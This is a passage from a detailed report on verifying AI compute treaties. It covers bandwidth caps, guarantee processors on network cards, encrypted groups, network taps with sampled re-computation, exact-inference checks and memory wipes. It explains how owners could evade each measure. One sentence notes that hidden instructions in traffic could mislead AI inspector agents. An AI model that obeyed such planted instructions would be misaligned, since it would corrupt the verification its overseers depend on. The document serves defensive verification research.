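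However, DeepSeek's reading groups also have to send their intermediate results to the generating groups. According to Zhao and colleagues, these results take up about 70 kilobytes per token, so the cap would let through the results for fewer than two tokens a second. Reading and generating would therefore have to happen inside one group, but a limit of 128 chips is too small even for the 144 chips that generate answers. Owners could rearrange their systems, probably at some loss of efficiency, but they would press for larger groups or faster links. If the verifier raised the cap to 9 megabits a second, the communication time for the 70-billion-parameter training run above would fall to about 2.5 seconds a step. That is less than the computing time, so the chips could exchange results while computing, and the cap would barely slow the run.

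Images and video are harder to accommodate under a cap than text because their files are much larger. Scher and Thiergart say the cap might have to rule out generating them on most machines, with extra oversight for the groups that still do.

Owners also need to load models onto the machines. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 405B would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier would have to control what passes during these periods. If training results could leave, groups could use each period to synchronise. At six seconds a step, they would do nearly 29,000 steps between synchronisations. This would be a poor way to train a model from scratch, since 500 steps already caused losses in the 1.1-billion-parameter experiment.

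It could work better for reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing can go into generating the attempts, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of text generation a critical bottleneck. An observer who sees only how much data crosses the links cannot distinguish this work from serving users. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 2025, scattered machines generated the attempts and a central cluster did the learning.

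If a state did this under the 1-megabit cap, the group that does the learning could receive about 59,000 tokens a second, or 5 billion a day, even without compression. The generating groups would also need updated copies of the model. A copy with 70 billion parameters is 140 GB, which would take 13 days to send over the capped link but about three seconds at 50 GB/s during a fast period. The groups would then be working with a model up to two days old. This would probably make the learning less efficient, but the cap would not prevent the learning.

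The learning itself may fit inside a single group. One NVL72 rack already joins 72 accelerators, each with 900 GB/s in each direction, and a cap on the links between racks does not affect these connections. 72 H800s would need 4.4 years to complete all of V3's chip-hours. The rack's chips are more than twice as fast and would need about two years for the same work. V3's final tuning took only 5,000 chip-hours, which 72 H800s could do in three days. Reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of training since then, but Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how important guarantees about such work would be.

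A severe cap could therefore do a lot to enforce a ban on training very large models from scratch, at least until low-communication methods improve further. It could not enforce a ban on improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Enforcing that ban would require the verifier to find out what happens to the generated text, for instance by copying and checking the traffic between groups.

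## Replacing the network card with one that checks the work

Traffic between groups of accelerators already passes through network cards. A card with its own trusted processor could check the traffic inside the server and give the verifier only the result. This is the retrofit version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a concept originally developed by David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

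*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding first version, in which each accelerator sits in a tamper-responsive enclosure with a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator goes through this processor, which checks it against agreed rules. In the looser 2025 version, several accelerators can share one guarantee processor, and engineers can add the processor to existing machines.

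The guarantee processor produces a signed certificate. Petrie and colleagues explain that it might confirm that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, without giving the actual number. The owner can read every certificate before deciding whether to hand it over, and the processor sends nothing out without the owner's permission. Even a military site with no outside connection could take part.

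In principle, a developer could prove the same thing with mathematics alone, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. A guarantee processor is far cheaper, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

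### Four places for the processor

A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. The table compares the possible places to install one in a retrofit.

| Place | What it can observe | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Traffic to and from other servers, and possibly accelerator memory | Send data by another route, or fit an ordinary card |
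| Server management module | Power use and the state of the board, and possibly accelerator memory | Feed it false readings, or swap the module |
| Card in a spare expansion slot | Samples of accelerator memory | Substitute false samples, or unplug the card |
| Control processors already on the chip | Everything on the chip | Get the maker to sign different firmware |

The processors on the chip can observe the most, but they depend on the maker's signature, as a firmware licence does. The other three places can hold a device from a different company.

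An interlock, Petrie and Aarne's term for a device on the main data path, is harder to deceive than a device in the management module or a spare slot. It checks the same data that the other servers receive, so an owner who falsified that data would also spoil their own training run. The verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box, so one design could work with chips from several makers. Modern network cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 GB/s.

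Amazon's Nitro cards are the closest commercial precedent. They handle security-sensitive operations and isolate customers' virtual machines. According to Petrie and colleagues, Amazon was also working in 2025 on custom cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. Amazon has shown that a commercial cloud operator can run security functions on its own cards alongside Nvidia's accelerators. But a treaty would need a card that is secure against the operator, and Amazon is both the operator and the card's designer. Petrie and Aarne think other large cloud companies could replace their existing network hardware and procedures, though at considerable cost.

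### Forming an encrypted group

The cards can control which servers work together by encrypting the traffic between them. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that works roughly like this:

1. The owner declares the network, listing every device and the devices it may send data to.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in the declaration.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission to send them data. The authority replies with a signed approval, which can include a speed or time limit, and the recipients' public keys.
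4. The processor generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends these copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy, checks the sender's approval if the rules require this, and uses the key to read incoming data.

If the owner connects an undeclared server to the same cables, that server receives data it cannot read. This would put an adjustable cap on the size of a group, at least for traffic between servers.

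The protocol can also run without an outside authority if each processor looks up public keys in a stored table. The traffic is still encrypted, but nobody has to approve the group. Today such tables would typically come from the accelerator's maker. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacture of the cards publish its own table, so others can compare them.

Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI software often sends the same data to many devices. A group of 256 cards needs 256 keys this way, whereas a separate key for every pair would require 32,640. But an attacker who breaks into one card gets the session keys of every card that sends data to it, and can then read those cards' traffic and forge messages from them. To limit forgery, the cards could occasionally use their private keys, which they never share, to sign a record of what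 they have sent.

Some network switches add up the results passing through them, which they cannot do with encrypted data. Those switches would also need guarantee processors.

### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing capacity. The standard method they consider, AES-256, applies about 14 rounds of four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, so encrypting all the traffic on its fast links would take

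$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

of that capacity. Encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its memory, at 3,000 GB/s, would take about 11%.

The paper contains a misprint in the line for PCIe, the slower connection that leads to the network card. The printed formula repeats the 3,000 GB/s figure for memory but gives a result of 0.5%. That result fits the 128 GB/s that the paper gives for PCIe elsewhere:

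$$\frac{128 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Encrypting the traffic that a network card handles therefore takes little compute, and cards with their own encryption hardware would not need to use the accelerator for it at all.

For slower cards, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a secret random sample of the data blocks. If the recipients check one block in 100, they have about a 95% chance of catching an owner who alters 300 blocks. But the data then travels unencrypted, so the cards no longer control who can read it.

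### Counting operations across many accelerators

The cards could check compliance with a limit on the number of operations that go into a model. An owner might claim that 80% of a data centre is answering users' requests when all of it is training one model, or present a single large run as several unrelated small ones. To catch this, the cards have to track which accelerators contributed to each result.

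In Petrie and Aarne's design, each accelerator starts with its memory erased by switching the power off and on. Its guarantee processor then takes a new session number and sets its count to zero. From then on the processor keeps a log with one entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever it sends data, it sends the log too. When processor j receives a log from processor i, it keeps the higher count for each source s:

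$$L_j(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_j(s),\, L_i(s)\big).$$

The total behind a result is the sum of all the entries in the log.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

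The log stays small because each entry takes only about 28 bytes. A log covering a million accelerators is roughly 30 megabytes, which a card running at 100 GB/s can send in 0.3 milliseconds. More ambitious rules would require a record of every computing task. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or 10 GB/s for a million of them, which is more than a single device could store.

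An owner could try to hide earlier work by feeding its results back in as new outside data. The cards could require an auditor to confirm that the data came from elsewhere, or they could delay the use of new data. In one example, the system halts a run at 10^26 operations and holds outside data for three months before it can be used. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations through a chain of such runs would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

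The weakest part of the design is the count of each accelerator's own work, which it assumes the processor can obtain. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, the programs sent to it or its power use. A network card measures none of these, and the maker or the owner controls the parts that do. With only a trustworthy clock, the card would have to count the accelerator as always running at full speed, which would disadvantage honest owners just as a cautious licence issuer would.

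The method can also miss work that never leads to a message. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate reasoning for a model to learn from. In reinforcement learning, these attempts can use a lot of computing, so the count might be well below the true total.

### Routes around the card

The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data over fast links that bypass the network cards. If a training run fits inside the rack, the cards could carry little more than a model and some data going in and a changed model coming out.

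These links also interfere with the counting, because data can enter the rack through one card, cross to another accelerator over the fast links and leave through a second card. The second card's log would omit everything that came in with the data. To prevent this, all 72 network cards would have to share one log and treat the rack as a single large accelerator. The total would still be an upper limit, but each job's total would include the work of unrelated jobs in the same rack.

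A rack has other connections. A separate network with its own switches links the servers to the internet and to stored data, and a third network carries management traffic. The host processor sends instructions to the accelerators from inside the server. Petrie and Aarne's full design assumes that the interlock is the only way in, but replacing the cards on one network leaves these other connections in place.

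The owner can also remove the new card. A covert cheater might do this for a few weeks on a few hundred servers and report the cards as broken. The verifier would notice the missing certificates but, as with attestation, would have to distinguish cheating from real failures. The cheater could instead leave the card in place and connect a second one that the verifier doesn't know about. Only an enclosure around the server can reliably prevent or reveal these changes.

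In the original flexHEG design, the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless the owner installs an authorised update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A network card can block only network traffic, so after an open breach each rack could continue working on its own, and the owner could reconnect the racks with ordinary cards. Network cards suit a retrofit because operators can exchange them easily, but this also makes the retrofit easy to undo. If each swap takes ten minutes and each accelerator has one card, 35 technicians could replace the cards for 2,048 accelerators in about ten hours, and a thousand technicians could replace those for a million accelerators in a week of round-the-clock work.

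### Trusting the card's own chip

The card requires trust in the guarantee processor instead of the accelerator, but the processor raises the same fears of back doors and stolen keys.

In the conference talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says that both the owner and the governing authority must be able to trust the device. The owner has to be confident that it will never expose or alter the owner's data, whatever updates come later. The authority has to be confident that the owner cannot run forbidden computations, even with secret help from a foreign government. Dalrymple wants the authority to be able to update the rules as often as every ten minutes, through a connection that lets data in but not out.

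The processor could require several parties to sign new rules, so that no government could impose them alone. Petrie and colleagues add that owners might have a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, such as only a limit on the size of a group, which would protect them from ever stricter demands. But if someone found a security flaw in the minimal version, nobody could force owners to stop using it.

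Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to make the processor itself more trustworthy:

- **Open designs and random inspection.** The designers publish the full design, and inspectors compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Scans that reach every layer usually destroy the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample.
- **Reprogrammable chips.** FPGAs are chips with a regular structure that users configure after manufacture. Auditors can read the configuration, and the irregularities of a hidden circuit may be easier to spot. Engineers can also vary the layout from card to card, so that someone who plants a circuit in the factory cannot know what it will be connected to.
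- **Several makers.** Each card carries three processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and decide by majority.

Random inspection works best against a back door in the shared design, because every chip would contain it and one good scan could expose it. It works much less well if a maker alters only the few thousand chips that its own government plans to misuse, since a small sample could easily miss them. However, the maker would also have to get the cards with those chips into the right servers, which is harder if inspectors hand out the cards at random.

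A majority vote makes it harder for a single maker to cheat, but if the United States and China each make one processor, whoever makes the third has great power. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several makers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the accelerator. It is doubtful that rival states could ever agree to trust the same chip, so some researchers prefer methods that do not require them to.

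### Prototypes and funding

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in 2025 is much simpler than the network card. It measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside and is not on the data path. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on an open-source proof of concept made from standard components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

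Power readings can show that an accelerator is busy, but identifying the computation from them is much harder. *ShadowScope* (2025), which studies how to check GPU programs using such physical signals, describes the signals as fragile and noisy. In earlier studies of small devices, the useful signal was sometimes less than a thousandth as strong as the noise. Signals from an accelerator are even harder to interpret because it does thousands of things at once.

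Private donors have funded further work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a round of about $4.1 million, though the fund warned that some might not go ahead. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. TamperSec was to receive $461,000. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, also lists $500,000 in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to build flexHEG prototypes.

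Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the four projects (the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automated checks) total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

It is unclear whether any of the funded groups had a working guarantee processor on a network card by late 2026. In the published designs, the processor is still to be developed, starting with a study of whether existing Nvidia or Amazon cards could do the job. Using those cards would save time, but it would again make a Chinese verifier depend on American companies.

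## Taps on network cables and re-computation of samples

Cankaya's paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a system meant to avoid shared chips. Each side brings its own checking equipment, and simple optical parts that both sides can inspect control what each device receives and sends. Network taps record what enters and leaves the accelerators, which stay unchanged, and the parties later rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check whether the results match. Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and published it to attract corrections.

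### The case against a shared chip

The flexHEG design depends on a guarantee processor that both the owner and the verifier trust. Cankaya thinks researchers should give such projects low priority, because nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaws. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage would be hard to see even with an electron microscope. The random scans that Petrie and Aarne propose might miss it.

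The same problem arose earlier in nuclear arms control. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. The CIVET system analysed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware, and showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. According to Cankaya, three decades of such work produced no electronics that both sides could trust, except extremely minimal chips. One review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

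This history is good evidence that rivals would refuse to let a shared processor near their secrets. It is weaker evidence that such a processor would fail to catch cheating, since a flaw in one maker's chip matters less if the results from several makers' chips have to match. Cankaya's design also needs trusted chips, but neither side has to trust the other's. Each side relies on some hardware from domestic firms, and a state without a chip industry would have to use hardware from an ally.

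### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a model that runs on a monitored group of a few hundred accelerators. The group is large enough to hold the whole model, so the heavy traffic between chips stays inside it. The question arrives on the front-end link, the cable that connects the group to the outside, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on this link copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' requests.

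The tap has fixed circuits and no software. It divides the traffic into blocks, computes a hash of each block, signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. The hashes are commitments, which fix the content of the traffic without revealing it. The tap does not timestamp the hashes, because it could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp. Instead, the owner and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The owner keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work.

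Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the traffic behind them. Altered traffic would give a different hash, so the owner cannot rewrite the record after learning which hashes the verifier picked. The traffic goes to an isolated auditing room inside the owner's building. The room holds at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The owner trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.

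Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, runs the request again on the declared model, and compares the results. It then screens the work for violations, such as using a model that is not on an agreed list. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it may contain nothing more than the hashes that passed.

The clusters need fast accelerators for these re-runs, but nobody has to trust the accelerators. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs and withholds the owner's claimed result. A compromised accelerator cannot fake a match with a result it has never received, so it has to run the computation.

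Rules about what people may use a model for are harder to check automatically. Cankaya suggests inspector agents, which are AI models that read the records and return a verdict. Someone could mislead these agents by hiding instructions in the traffic. But as long as the owner keeps the traffic, the verifier can recheck it later with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

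Storing the traffic should be affordable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips serving users reads at most 85 kilobytes of text a second, or about 7 gigabytes a day. In estimating the cost of the taps, Cankaya assumes that the link carries at most a hundred times as much data as the requests and answers. Even at that limit, the owner would store about 730 gigabytes a day for the group. Cankaya lists the actual make-up of this traffic as an open question. It affects more than storage, because the owner also has to account for everything that leaves the group, including administrators' sessions. It is unclear how far ordinary data-centre software would allow that.

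### Glass splitters and one-way links

The verifier's tap could leak the owner's secrets. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre addresses most of this risk by giving the owner exactly the same hashes as the verifier. In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. The owner recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and a secret message added by the tap would cause a mismatch.

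A dishonest tap could send correct hashes but still hide a message in their timing or in small variations in the light. The owner therefore adds a relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and resends it with the owner's own laser at times the owner chooses. To let the verifier check that the relay hasn't changed the hashes, a second splitter after the relay returns a copy to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

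The verifier's challenges enter the auditing room through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The owner can also put splitters on the link to check that no light travels backwards.

Both sides need to inspect only these optical parts, which contain no logic and are simple enough to check under a microscope. If inspecting a part would destroy it, technicians can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

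The verifier's device in the auditing room could still leak information by giving a wrong answer on purpose. This would block the verdict, and the missing verdict would convey one bit. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate. Even a few bits could matter, because the verifier's devices in the room have access to the owner's models and data.

Cankaya says engineers could in principle build the system from off-the-shelf components, but some of the parts don't exist yet. The monitored cable needs an active warden, a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of ordinary traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built one from a reprogrammable network switch, but a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. Cankaya's aim of deploying the system within weeks or months therefore looks optimistic.

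### Why a second run can give a different answer

Re-computation is useful only if honest work gives the same result twice, and with AI software it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

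An accelerator splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can make the model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model without any random choice of words and got 80 different answers.

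If the verifier has to accept such differences, the owner can exploit them. The owner could choose words that carry a hidden message, or process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones and blame any mismatch on rounding.

Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that nearly all of this variation is predictable. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same prompt ten times at each of three batch sizes on seven types of Nvidia accelerator. For each combination of accelerator type and batch size, all ten runs gave identical numbers. Results also matched across different H100 and H200 products, but not across chips with different designs for multiplying matrices.

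Wider tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. Cankaya found only one source of real randomness, a type of operation in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. It affected a few models that store their parameters as low-precision whole numbers. For one of these models, switching to another routine removed the randomness.

To repeat a result exactly, the verifier needs to know the chip type, the exact model, how the owner divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one number per step.

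The verifier can re-compute samples on a different kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of Nvidia accelerators on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. With Nvidia's CUTLASS software library, it matched the A100, H100, L40 and L40S in every test. In one layer's attention block, the part that relates words to one another, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens.

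Results from Nvidia's standard library were harder to reproduce, because the library chooses among many routines according to the size of the calculation. On an L40, this choice alone changed 71% of the values in one step, so Cankaya had to catalogue the choices for each type of chip. One mismatch remained on the H100, where 37.9% of the values in one step differed for a text of 100 tokens because the library had used a proprietary routine.

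These results make exact checks of served models plausible, but they come from the designer of the system that depends on them. The program covers one small model on Nvidia chips. To check Huawei's accelerators, a verifier would need either a similar study of how they round numbers or trustworthy copies of them.

Exact results also reveal less about hidden requests than Cankaya hopes. In these tests, batch size stopped affecting the output when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra undeclared request would not show up in the output. Cankaya cites a longer average prompt, about 5,400 tokens, on the service OpenRouter. An extra request is easier to detect while the model writes its answer, although some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same output there too. DeepSeek's V4 software removes the effect of batch size. An agreement might have to require software in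 which batch size affects the output, so that the verifier can check the batch size.

### How many samples, and at what cost

Cankaya's basic plan is to re-run 50 batches of 64 requests each day, or 3,200 requests. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with 6,000 tokens per request, a day's re-runs take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if reproducing the rounding makes the work ten times slower.

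The 96% assumes that false records are scattered evenly. A cheater would more likely falsify whole batches, for example everything that one group of machines did overnight. In that case the verifier has made only 50 independent draws, and the chance of finding a false batch is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%.$$

Restoring a 95% chance would take about 3,000 batches. This requires 60 times as much computing, or around 1,800 processors, which is still few compared with a fleet of a million accelerators.

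### Checks that tolerate small differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept that results will differ slightly and measure whether they differ too much. Language models choose words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. In their Token-DiFR method, the owner and the verifier use the same seed. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a setting called the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier then calculates

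$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_o + T g_o),$$

where v is the token the verifier would have picked and o is the one the owner reported. If they are the same, δ is zero. A large average over many tokens suggests that the owner ran something else.

The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Each ran in nine configurations, with about a million tokens of output per configuration. Some configurations differed harmlessly, for instance in the type of accelerator, and others had a deliberate fault. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. With about 300 tokens, the verifier could almost always detect that the provider had compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. Detecting a subtler fault, compression of the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

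The method worked less well when the verifier had to allow for several types of hardware. For the largest model, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though other ways of combining the scores did better.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The owner also saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state, and the verifier compares it with its own fingerprint. But a match does not prove that the model wrote the text, because an owner could produce a valid fingerprint by running the declared model over any text.

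Both methods are fast because the verifier feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times quicker than generating it again. The single pass weakens one of Cankaya's safeguards because the untrusted accelerator receives the owner's claimed words as input, although the trusted computer can still withhold the fingerprint.

DiFR suits customers who suspect a company of serving a cheaper model than it advertises. A state that cheats would try to stay within the differences the verifier tolerates, so exact re-computation is better where the hardware and software allow it.

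The parties could also replace the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs. Karvonen and colleagues consider these impractical, because proving a 2,000-token answer token by token would take about 18 days. Cankaya would instead check only a sample of requests and prove one pass over the whole text for each. One such proof took 803 seconds on one A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters. He calculates that 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, the proofs use whole numbers and do not reproduce the accelerator's rounding, so they cannot yet replace exact checks.

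### Work that stays inside the machines

Reinforcement learning can fit inside a single rack, so capping the links between groups does not stop it. A tap on the front-end link does not record this work directly, but it makes the result harder to use. If the owner secretly improved a model and served it to users, its answers would not match a re-run of the declared model. If the owner sent the new model elsewhere, the transfer would appear in the committed traffic and the owner would have to explain it. The owner could still avoid both checks by leaving the model in the machines' memory and waiting.

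Memory wiping is meant to close this gap. The owner fills all the memory in a group of machines with data that the verifier can predict, which leaves no room for anything else. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. After the wipe, the owner has to reload everything through the tapped link.

The verifier could send this data over the network, but that would be slow. Filling the 500 terabytes in a large rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design therefore generates the data on the machines themselves, as samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*. Each location n receives a label

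$$L(n) = H\big(n, L(p_1), \ldots, L(p_k)\big),$$

where H is a hash function and p_1 to p_k are earlier locations. To work out a missing label, a cheater has to recompute a chain of earlier ones. The method is secure if the cheater cannot finish this within the time limit.

In Amodo's tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within the one-millisecond limit, and the shortest chain required 65,536. A processor 1.6 times as fast could have completed that chain in time. Replies inside a data centre should take microseconds, though, so a verifier could set a stricter limit. With a limit of a tenth of a millisecond, a cheater would need a processor 16 times as fast as the one tested.

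The first wipe was on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and covered more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured speeds on a server with H200 accelerators. Amodo later corrected its first published results because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

Amodo scaled the corrected measurements to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. Nobody has timed a wipe of a GB200. The disks are slow because they cannot sustain their advertised speed. A one-terabyte drive rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of machine time without disks but at least 14% with them, so machines with little or no local storage would be much easier to monitor.

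Amodo expects less than one gigabyte per system to escape the wipe, far too little to hold a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes. A bigger weakness is that a machine might fetch the right answer from a neighbour's memory, which Cankaya says takes only one or two microseconds. He knows of no demonstration that a timing check can distinguish this from the machine reading its own memory. The verifier would have to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them from each other, and network switches also have memory.

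### Taps around training clusters

Taps on front-end links suit machines that serve models, because the traffic is mostly text and files. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. For the whole retrofit, he sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on it.

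A large training run does not fit inside a group of a few hundred chips. The verifier could draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, but the taps would then miss the traffic between its servers. The verifier could instead tap the links inside the cluster, which carry far more data. If each of 128 chips sends 50 gigabytes a second, as DeepSeek's could, their combined traffic is about 75 million times the 85 kilobytes of text a second that a similar group reads from users. Taps could record only random samples of this traffic. Amodo is studying whether the fastest optical links still work when a splitter diverts some of their light.

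Exact re-computation is also unproven for training. The calculations that update a model often use the kind of addition that made some of Cankaya's results random. He reports that DeepSeek already prefers alternatives because they make training more stable. But nobody has repeated his experiments on a training run, and training is the activity that an agreement is most likely to limit.

### Guards and hidden channels

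The taps work only if data cannot leave by another route. Someone could carry a disk out of the building, connect an unrecorded cable, or send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and every device they touch, as well as shielding, filters and jamming to block hidden signals.

He does not try to block such signals completely, but thinks it realistic to keep them below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, leaking a 140-gigabyte model would take about 35 years. But at 17 bits per token, the same channel could carry about 5 million tokens of text a day, enough for the answers from a forbidden use of the model. A leak of this size therefore matters little for a ban on moving models but a lot for a ban on certain uses of them.

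None of this equipment can stop an accelerator. If the owner expels the guards and inspectors, the commitments end and the machines keep running. However, the verifier needs no help from the accelerators' maker, and the owner could not use a stolen chip key to forge the tap's records.

### Trials at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are testing parts of this approach. One of them, Amodo, is building a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. DiFR tolerates small differences, so the pilot will not test exact re-computation.

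The start-up Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which outsiders attack the equipment. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the first set-up, which adds monitoring to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. The host institute runs the red team that tries to defeat the system, and Amodo says this team has government funding. The institute sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand, and the parties have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

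Neither company appears to have published results from these trials. Amodo's corrected wipe times are the closest to a published setback. Both trials are also small. A trial with sixteen accelerators can show whether the equipment works and how a red team gets around it, but not how often compliant machines would fail a check in a fleet of a million.

### When an honest owner fails a check

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the owner cannot produce traffic that matches a commitment, the owner fails outright. This rule has to be strict because a cheater would rather lose a record than reveal it, so honest owners will need backup copies. If a re-run gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have been faulty. If the clusters in the auditing room disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room, and the parties have to find out which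 cluster is wrong.

Even rare faults would cause regular false alarms. If one honest record in 10,000 fails and the verifier checks 3,000 a day, there will be about 110 false alarms a year.

Another re-run can rule out some causes of a mismatch. If the result now matches, the fault was in the auditing room. If it still differs, either the record is false or the owner's accelerator made an error during the original run. To tell these apart, the verifier can take more samples from the same machines and hours, since a random error should affect only one or a few answers, while a falsely declared model should fail repeatedly.

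Repeated failures can also be innocent. A state whose engineers had recorded the wrong software version, for example, would fail check after check. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone found it. They also cite tests in which some companies serving the Kimi K2 model matched the reference version's tool use only 61% to 72% of the time.

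To clear itself, that state might have to show inspectors its logs, software or machines, which the auditing room was supposed to keep secret. A verifier that wanted those secrets would have a reason to cause false alarms, and the cap on tolerated failures would have to account for that too. Cankaya leaves the rules for such an investigation to the negotiators.

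## Sealed enclosures around servers and racks

Someone who wants to steal an attestation key, swap a network card or add a hidden cable has to work on the equipment unobserved. A sealed enclosure makes this harder to do or harder to hide. Most of the experience with enclosures comes from banks, which keep their most valuable keys in tamper-responsive modules, and from nuclear inspectors, who use tamper-evident seals and cameras.

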